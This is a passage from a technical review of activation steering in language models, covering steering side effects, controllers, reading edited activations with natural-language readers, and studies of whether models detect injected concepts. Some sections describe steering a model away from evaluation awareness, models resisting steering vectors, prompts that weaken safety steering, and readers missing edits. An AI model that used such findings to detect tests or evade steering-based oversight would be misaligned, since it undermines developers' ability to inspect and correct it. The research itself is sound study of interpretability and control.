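| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Averaged difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR adjusts its strength to the activation at each token. The averaged difference, the simplest steering vector, lost 0.83 points of relevance for every point it gained on the concept score. HyperSteer and FLAS lost about 0.36, A-PSR lost 0.14, and prompting lost less than 0.04. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose to 0.48 for A-PSR and 0.67 for FLAS. FLAS also scored below prompting on both models in these tests, although it had beaten prompting on the smaller one in its developers' comparison.

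The suite also measures knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. Together with relevance and fluency, these make eleven measures of side effects. The loss on each measure is the drop in performance divided by the measure's full range, and the composite loss is the average of the eleven losses. A-PSR's composite loss was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one.

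Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite loss. The composite loss gives its eleven measures equal weight, so the researchers tested whether the result depended on that by drawing a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of the draws on both models. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, it held in 89% on one model and 92% on the other.

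The damage was usually worse outside English, the language of the main test. HyperSteer's loss of relevance on the larger model rose from 0.44 in English to 0.82 with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, though the concept appeared about as strongly as it did in English. A loop that checked only for the concept would not have detected the extra loss of relevance.

Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. On the smaller model, some vectors raised scores on the knowledge test MMLU at low strengths, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Side effects can therefore come from overlap between the steered concept and the ability, as well as from general disturbance.

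### How repeated edits build up

Later tokens can pick up part of an edit through the attention cache. If every token carries the same edit, each one also picks it up from earlier tokens.

A simplified calculation shows how this can compound. Suppose attention in each layer copies 5% of whatever it finds along the steering direction. If every token carries the edit, the amount along that direction grows by 5% per layer and reaches about 2.7 times the original push after 20 layers (1.05²⁰). If edited tokens receive only a tenth of the attention, it grows by 0.5% per layer and reaches 1.1 times the original. A strength that is harmless at the start of an answer could therefore become excessive once edited tokens dominate the cache. This growth levels off because attention weights sum to 1 and the number of layers is fixed. Real layers may also cancel the direction or amplify it.

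The text has no such limit. If an edit makes the model repeat a phrase, the repeated phrase becomes part of the context and makes further repetition more likely, even after the edits stop.

Whether edits build up in practice depends on how often they occur. Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token could make the output incoherent. VERS edits only at paragraph breaks, and the traces it left in the cache barely affected later tokens.

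The position of the edits matters too. In tests on a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used steering factors of up to 50 on either the last prompt token or all generated tokens, but only up to 5 on all prompt tokens and 3 on all tokens. These are the ends of the ranges tested, not exact breaking points, but they suggest that coherence doesn't depend only on the number of edits. Changing the entire prompt may be especially harmful because it alters the model's record of what the user asked.

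### One edit, some edits or all of them

A single strong edit can partly replace many weak ones. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β that an edit at token j needs in order to match edits of strength λ at a whole set of tokens S:

β = λ · (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ, summing over the tokens i in S

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of token i before any edit. If the set receives 40% of the attention and token j receives 4%, the single edit must be ten times as strong. The match is exact if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the change in attention score caused by the steering direction. When Zhu and Zhu compared one edit with 128 edits of strength 0.1 in a real model, the strength from the formula gave the smallest average error of the strengths they tried.

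Matching one head's output is weak evidence of which schedule is better, so they also measured behaviour. They steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusing harmful requests and measured its general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each number of edited tokens, they chose the strength that produced the most refusals while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's MMLU-Pro score. A short run of edits achieved most of the effect of editing every token. Longer runs added a little control but reduced general ability further.

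They then compared short runs of edited tokens with steering that continues through the whole answer. The continuous methods kept the strength constant, let it fade, or used one of two adaptive methods to set it from the current activation. Some continuous methods gave more control in some tasks, but none was consistently better at both control and preserving ability. Editing one token generally preserved the most ability, and editing five gave stronger control.

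One reason may be that later tokens need not attend to an early edit. They do so when their queries match its key, and the edit does not directly change their own vectors. For a loop that reads and writes repeatedly, the result favours writing once and then reading to see the effect, at least for behaviours that persist once started.

Software can also edit the hidden state at a random subset of tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the edit at token t is mₜ·α·v, where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.25, about 250 of 1,000 tokens receive the full edit. Adjusting p, like adjusting α, trades the strength of the behaviour against fluency. A variant treats the opening tokens of the prompt as one block, because early tokens have an unusually large influence on what follows.

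### Writing only when a reading calls for it

A conditional writer uses a detector to decide when to act. The detector must be fast enough to run at every token, so it is usually a small classifier or a dot product with a stored direction. A-PSR, developed by Heyman and Vandeputte, combines the detector and the writer. At each layer, a trained gate g reads the activation and sets the size of the edit:

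h′ = h + α·g(h)·v

If g(h) is close to zero, the token stays almost unchanged. In the table above, A-PSR was the best steering method and beat prompting on the combined score, though with larger side effects.

The gate alone does not explain this. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also tests a gated version that acts at a single layer, the same one that many ungated methods use. On the larger model, this version raised the combined score by 0.93, compared with 0.58 for ReFT-r1, a trained vector without such a gate. On the smaller model, with the same kind of concepts, it raised the score by only 0.32, compared with 0.45 for ReFT-r1. Acting at every layer may therefore matter as much as choosing the tokens.

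*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives every method the same direction, layer, strength and number of edits to isolate the value of choosing the right moment to edit. It compares detectors that use only the current token with detectors that also use the preceding ones, on tasks such as reducing toxic language.

Rare events are hard to detect without many false alarms, which helps explain why a classifier did not help Vitenko to spare useful checks of the model's reasoning. Given one paragraph break before a useful check and one other break, the classifier would score the first higher 84% of the time. But only about one break in 200 came before a useful check. If such a classifier caught four in five of those breaks and raised a false alarm at 10% of the others, then among 1,000 breaks it would find 4 of the 5 useful checks and raise about 100 false alarms.

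### Adjusting the strength as the model runs

A feedback controller measures how far the model is from a target and sets the next edit accordingly. If c* is the target and cₜ the measured value at step t, the error is eₜ = c* − cₜ. A standard design, the PID controller, calculates the edit uₜ from three terms:

uₜ = Kₚeₜ + Kᵢ(e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_d(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term is proportional to the current error, the second to the sum of all errors so far, and the third to the latest change in the error.

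*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats the model's layers as the steps and shows that common steering methods use only the proportional term. It proves that such methods can keep the model stable but cannot remove a persistent error. A small example shows why. Let the target be 1, let half the current level fade at each step, and let the controller add K times the error:

cₜ₊₁ = 0.5cₜ + K(1 − cₜ)

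The level settles at K/(K + 0.5), which is 0.5 for K = 0.5 and 0.67 for K = 1. Above K = 1.5, the level swings ever more widely instead of settling, so no stable setting gets past 0.75. Some error always remains because the push depends on it, and without a push nothing would offset the fading. Using the sum of past errors solves this, because the sum can supply a steady push when the current error is zero. If the model cannot reach the target, however, the sum keeps growing and could drive the strength past the comprehension threshold, so a controller for a language model would need an upper limit.

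Other controllers act while a model is producing output. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies one to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot fail its task because the value did not respond to what was happening. The new controller measures the error at each time step and recalculates a separate strength for each neuron. To steer height, for example, it uses a target of twice the initial height.

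Politeness in a language model is harder to measure than a robot's height, which can be measured independently of the neurons that the controller changes. If the controller measures the activation along the same direction that it pushes, the measured value rises whether or not the model becomes more polite. In Zhu and Zhu's comparison, adapting the strength of the edits to the activation had no consistent advantage over making a few edits at the start.

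### Reading after a write

The second reading in a cycle has to work on an activation that someone has changed. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B with 58 concepts. For each one, they compared activations from 64 pairs of passages to make a steering vector v. They then ran the model on 48 educational web texts and changed the activation of every token at layer 12:

h′ = h + α·m·v

where m is the median activation length at that layer. An NLA described the resulting activations, and another model judged whether the description mentioned the concept or was drifting towards it. They left out xylophones, because that vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones.

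The NLA could name concepts that the text did not contain, so readers can still work after a write. But its success depended on both the layer and the strength. The standard version did better with activations from layer 12 or 18 than from its own layer 24, so a reader that reads only one layer can miss an edit made elsewhere.

The late accuracy bonus made the NLA worse at this job, probably because the judge checked claims only against the text and its possible continuations. If a vector adds "ocean" to the hidden state for a text about tax, a description that mentions the ocean looks false to the judge.

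Strong edits might also hide what was there before. In the earlier example, where the NLA had an FVE of 0.70, its reconstruction differed from the original activation by about 24 degrees on average. An edit at right angles to the activation turns it by the same angle at a strength of about 0.45. Below that strength, a general measure of reconstruction cannot show whether the description captured the edit. At a strength of 1, the edit and the original activation have equal length, and the description must divide its limited space between them. Bazzani and Mossing tested only whether the injected concept appeared, so their test does not show how well the NLA still reported the rest.

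If the reader names the concept the writer added, that shows only that the vector reached the reader, not that the model used it. Added vectors can stay in the residual stream almost unchanged for most of a forward pass, so a reader at a higher layer of the same token may be decoding what the writer put in. Reading at a later, unedited token is a better way to check whether the model used the vector.

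Readings taken after an edit can change along with the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 away from evaluation awareness, varying the strength in steps from 0 to −0.1. On the three evaluations where the model showed noticeable awareness to begin with, stronger steering made signs of it steadily rarer in both the NLA's descriptions and the model's own writing. Models may also notice or correct an injection, which further complicates the reading taken afterward.

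### The cost of reading live

An NLA description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating another 500,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues measured a speed of 21 milliseconds per token for a 3-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the answer would take 21 seconds to generate and the descriptions nearly three hours. Larger models would usually take longer.

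An audit of a finished transcript can produce its descriptions in parallel on many processors, but a live loop must produce them one after another, because the model has to wait for each reading before it generates the next token. Writing to the hidden state adds less delay, since the reconstructor needs only one partial forward pass per description.

There are several ways to reduce the cost:

| Schedule for a 1,000-token answer | Descriptions | Tokens generated for reading |
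|---|---|---|
| Every token, 500 tokens each | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Every token, 150 tokens each | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Only the 1% of tokens that a fast detector flags | 10 | 5,000 |
| Averages over windows of 256 tokens | 4 | 2,000 |

Bazzani and Mossing limited descriptions to 150 tokens during training, which still leaves far more reading than writing. Their averaged windows take little compute, but they dilute brief signals and react slowly because a 256-token window must fill first.

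Using a fast detector to decide when to run the slow reader seems most practical for a live loop. The reader then runs only on what the detector flags, so the loop misses anything the detector misses. Checking between turns avoids most of the waiting but leaves the current answer unchanged.

### Passing a hidden state to another model

A loop could use one model's hidden state to guide another without turning the state into text. This requires translating the state, because the two models use different directions and often have activations of different sizes.

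*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an intermediate state of reasoning from a model with 160 million parameters (the sender) to one with 410 million (the receiver). Both models read the same passage and a question that required several steps. A linear map translated activations from layer 8 of the sender for use at layer 16 of the receiver. After rescaling to length 1, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own. The table shows how often the receiver's output contained the right answer to 396 questions.

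| What the receiver worked from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Its own state | 8.8% |
| Text written by the sender | 8.3% |
| Its own state plus a very small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend, with a weight of 0.30 | 4.9% |
| The translated state | 0.3% |
| The translated state, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| A translated state from a different question | 0.6% |
| A random vector of the right length | 0.0% |

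The apparent gain in the third row is within the margin of error. Taking out the receiver's own state and putting it back gave exactly the normal 8.8%, so the software did not cause the collapse.

The translated vectors were much too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with about 69 for the receiver's activations. The cosine does not measure this difference. Correcting the length recovered only half a percentage point, so most of the damage came from the remaining error in direction.

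A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees and an error equal to 23% of the activation's length. Whether this error matters depends on which components it affects. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first number is much the same for every question and the sign of the second decides the answer. The vector (10, −1) has a cosine of 0.98 with it but gives the wrong answer. The linear map was trained to minimise the overall error, which gives no extra weight to the small differences that later layers depend on. The sixth and seventh rows fit this explanation. A translated state from the wrong question did about as badly as one from the right question, so there is no sign that the receiver could use what was specific to the question.

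The collapse after replacement is better supported than any conclusion about whether a sender could ever help. The receiver rarely answered correctly in the first place, and text from the sender did not help it, so the sender, a smaller model, may have had nothing useful to pass on.

Adding a direction to a model's state is less demanding than replacing the whole state. Vitenko used a similar linear map to move a steering direction between models, and the direction still shortened the larger models' reasoning because it only adjusted each receiver's own state. To transfer a complete state, Zhang and Xin recommend training the translator on what the receiver does with the vector rather than on how closely the vector matches. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer in much the same way within a single model.

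## Whether the model notices an injection

People who add a vector to a hidden state usually want to see the effect of the vector's content. If the model also notices the interference, the result mixes that effect with the effect of noticing. The model may report the interference, discount the added content, or treat the interference as information about its situation. For example, developers can steer a model away from evaluation awareness to see how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, but noticing the steering gives the model a new reason to suspect one.

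### Asking about an injected thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called *concept injection*:

1. Make a vector for a word such as "bread". Record the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that only some trials will contain one.
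3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Repeat the question without the vector to count false alarms.

A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injected vector, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

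Success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way up the model. The best strengths were 2 and 4. These numbers multiply the raw concept vector and are not fractions of the activation's length. When Lindsey injected the vector at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

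Even a successful report can contain invented details. Injected with a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as standing out unnaturally, which nothing in the experiment supports.

An injection can also mislead a model about its own past output. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect.

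### Ruling out simpler explanations

A model that has already started writing about bread could infer from its own words that something is steering it. The scoring rule excludes this by requiring the report to come before the concept. The vector might instead push the model towards "yes" whatever the question, but when Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", it did not answer "yes" more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought so that it can talk about bread. In another version, the prompt let the model discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

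The check for a general "yes" bias, by contrast, found one in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into this model in *Detecting the Disturbance*. In one setting, the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for a question about an injected thought, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts were nearly identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength. A "yes" from this model is therefore no evidence that it noticed anything, and other models need the same check.

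In the cache experiment described earlier, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the question, so the model could not read steered words or respond to a vector that was still active. The prompt that explained how detection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the prompt did not simply encourage the model to say "yes".

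Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect, and the answers to clear factual questions barely changed. But the injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Part of the effect on that question may therefore come from the injection shifting answers the model is unsure of.

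Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 50.1% to 84% across the 24 prompts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried. They averaged the accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. The best prompt contained meaningless filler text and asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient. A prompt that wrongly attributed the change to fine-tuned weights worked about as well as one that correctly described the injection, so the model apparently could not identify what kind of change it had undergone. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy instead, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

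A model's answer of "no" is weak evidence that it has not registered an injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 64-layer model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell steeply in the last two or three layers.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Adding a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything, so naming the concept is weaker evidence that it noticed than reporting an injection is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) studied the two separately with 821 concepts on two very large open models, counting only coherent replies. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of these replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%.

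The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also the most common wrong guess from Llama-3.1-405B. Wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later. When steering stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. These results suggest that the model often detects a disturbance first and guesses its content afterwards, and that continued steering pushes it towards the right word.

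Their controls also showed how easily steering produces false claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. At a layer and strength where this did not happen, it still claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections into itself more often than it made this claim, so false claims don't explain the whole effect.

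Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that content does survive in the cache. They asked their model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, with no vector active while it answered. The model's probabilities near the top layers conveyed up to 1.66 bits about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. It nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald accept that the information persists, but point out that it could make the right option more likely without the model recognising the concept as injected.

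### How an injection becomes a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma-3-27B detects an injection. They broke the output of the model's MLPs into features, using separately trained networks that imitate the MLPs. In their account, *gate* features in the later layers make the model say "no" by default. An injection activates many *evidence carriers*, features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates.

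The researchers tested this by resetting features to the values they have without an injection. Resetting the top 200 gates lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection, so that the model only had to name the concept, resetting the gates lowered its success rate much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them seems essential.

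A single direction that promotes "yes" cannot fully explain these reports, because a vector and its opposite can both trigger detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted each concept's vector from the other's, which gave two opposite vectors per pair. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection for both vectors.

The ability to tell whether there was an injection seems to come from training done after the model has learned to predict text. The version of Gemma not trained for chat reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo models with public checkpoints, false alarms did not fall to nearly zero after training on example answers, but only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

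Chat models may register more injections than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training one constant vector to improve these reports raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. They also cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained an adapter that detected up to 95.5% of injections. Training can therefore make detection much more reliable, whether or not developers intend it to.

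Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the mechanism in attention instead. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model had not yet written any steered output that it could read. The table averages six ways of labelling the tokens.

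| Model | Right token named | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. The scores are high partly because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

Zou and colleagues found that, in each model, 32 middle-layer attention heads influenced whether the model reported a token at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it named. When they combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one token with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the token where the second group's injection was made. Macar and colleagues had found that disabling attention in any single layer hardly affected detection. The two results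 need not conflict, because locating a token requires moving information between tokens, and Zou and colleagues changed heads in several layers at once.

Random vectors are much harder for models to notice than concept vectors. In Lindsey's test, the model reported a random vector in only 9 of 100 trials, even when it was as long as a concept vector at strength 8. When Zou and colleagues used random vectors, their models located the injection less often than they would have by guessing. The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" and the one that removed doubt from a model's reasoning both used random vectors as controls. Such a control can show that the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. Because models notice random vectors less often, however, it cannot rule out that the model noticed the meaningful vector. A vector for an unrelated concept would be a closer comparison.

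### Finding the place and judging the strength

A question with several possible answers avoids the "yes" bias. Although Llama-3.1-8B failed the yes/no test, Hahami and colleagues found that it could identify with up to 88% accuracy which of ten sentences had received an injection. It could also identify with up to 83% accuracy which of two sentences had received the stronger injection (guessing gives 50%). It could do both mostly when the injections were in the first several layers. The researchers suggest that the model needs many further layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, while the disturbance fades.

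A model may not need much insight into its own processing to locate an injection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear classifier trained to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using the activation at the last prompt token. The model was OLMo 3 32B, and the vectors injected at its first layer were four times as long as a typical activation. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before the model had any training, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

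Strong injections evidently leave a trace that spreads through the network regardless of what the network has learned, and training teaches the model to report that trace. The model may not use the same trace as the classifier. Its accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling to 37.7% at layer 6.

In June 2026, researchers tested whether five open models could learn to label injections from examples in the prompt. Each example was a turn of conversation with an injected concept, followed by the correct label. The model then had to label an injection of a concept not in the examples. In one task, the labels were "early", "middle" and "late", for injections at layers about 15%, 50% and 85% of the way up the model. In another, the labels were "low", "medium" and "high", for the strength of the injection.

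All five models learned to name the layer better than chance, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did best on both tasks. Both gave sensible labels for strengths between those in the examples, so they had learned more than three fixed patterns. Qwen generalised better than Gemma to layers not in the examples. The layer task worked best with injections at 1 to 1.75 times the comprehension threshold. Injections that strong disrupt simple arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about gentle steering.

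In another experiment, the model had to use an injection as a signal. It was told to add two numbers, but to double the result if it detected a particular emotion, such as anger, and to ignore other injected concepts. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B again did best. Gemma handled anger, joy, sadness and love well, but not fear or disgust. In a harder task, the model had to summarise an amendment to the US constitution, or the next amendment if it detected the emotion. Only Gemma did clearly better than the baseline across emotions, and with anger it had some success from the instructions alone.

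The models had to ignore other concepts, so noticing a general disturbance was not enough. The answers were also unrelated to the vector's content, since anger doesn't normally double a sum. An injection can therefore change behaviour through a rule the model has learned about injections. However, the prompt named the emotion to look for, and the researchers did not test whether an angry message would trigger the same rule.

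### Correcting course while steered

Models sometimes react to steering without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a vector for an unrelated topic at every token the models generated. They set the strength of each vector so that the models' first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

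In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the vector remained active throughout. Under steering, this model restarted in 7.4% of responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models corrected themselves successfully in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any silent recovery.

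The model can correct itself without noticing the vector, because the off-topic text is in its context. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the beginnings of steered answers without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Steering evidently makes it harder for the model to notice the error and to correct it.

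The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. Under steering, the model's continuation scored 30.4 when it followed a relevant passage written without steering, and 8.7 when it didn't. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Relevant text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the corrections or from some internal resistance to the vector.

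McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that respond differently to relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching these off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off comparable random features did not. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts to 31.7%. An ordinary instruction in the prompt could therefore weaken a steering vector meant to make the model safer, since the model can't distinguish useful steering from harmful steering.

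### An injection or just something odd

The most important objection is that a model that reports an injection may have detected only that its state is unusual. A high score on Lindsey's test can't rule this out, because "someone changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials without any injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

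Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, but they also reported many manipulated prompts as injections, possibly because the test gave them no other way to report something unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention. Llama did little better than guessing and often chose an injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. So the models may have passed the original test because they are sensitive to anything irregular.

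Some researchers set a strict standard for introspection, requiring the model to represent something about its own representations. A rule that reports tampering whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without meeting that standard. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change, does not rely on text the model has written, and does not directly translate the injected concept into words.

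Either kind of detection can distort a steering result. The difference between them matters more for what the model does next, because a model that cannot tell an injection from a strange prompt has weaker evidence that someone is tampering with it.

In most of these tests, the model was told to expect injections, which does not happen in ordinary steering. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept internally. The tests used vectors for single concepts, random vectors or sparse-autoencoder features. None used the difference between two NLA reconstructions, so it is unknown how easily a model would notice an edit made by rewriting a description of its hidden state.
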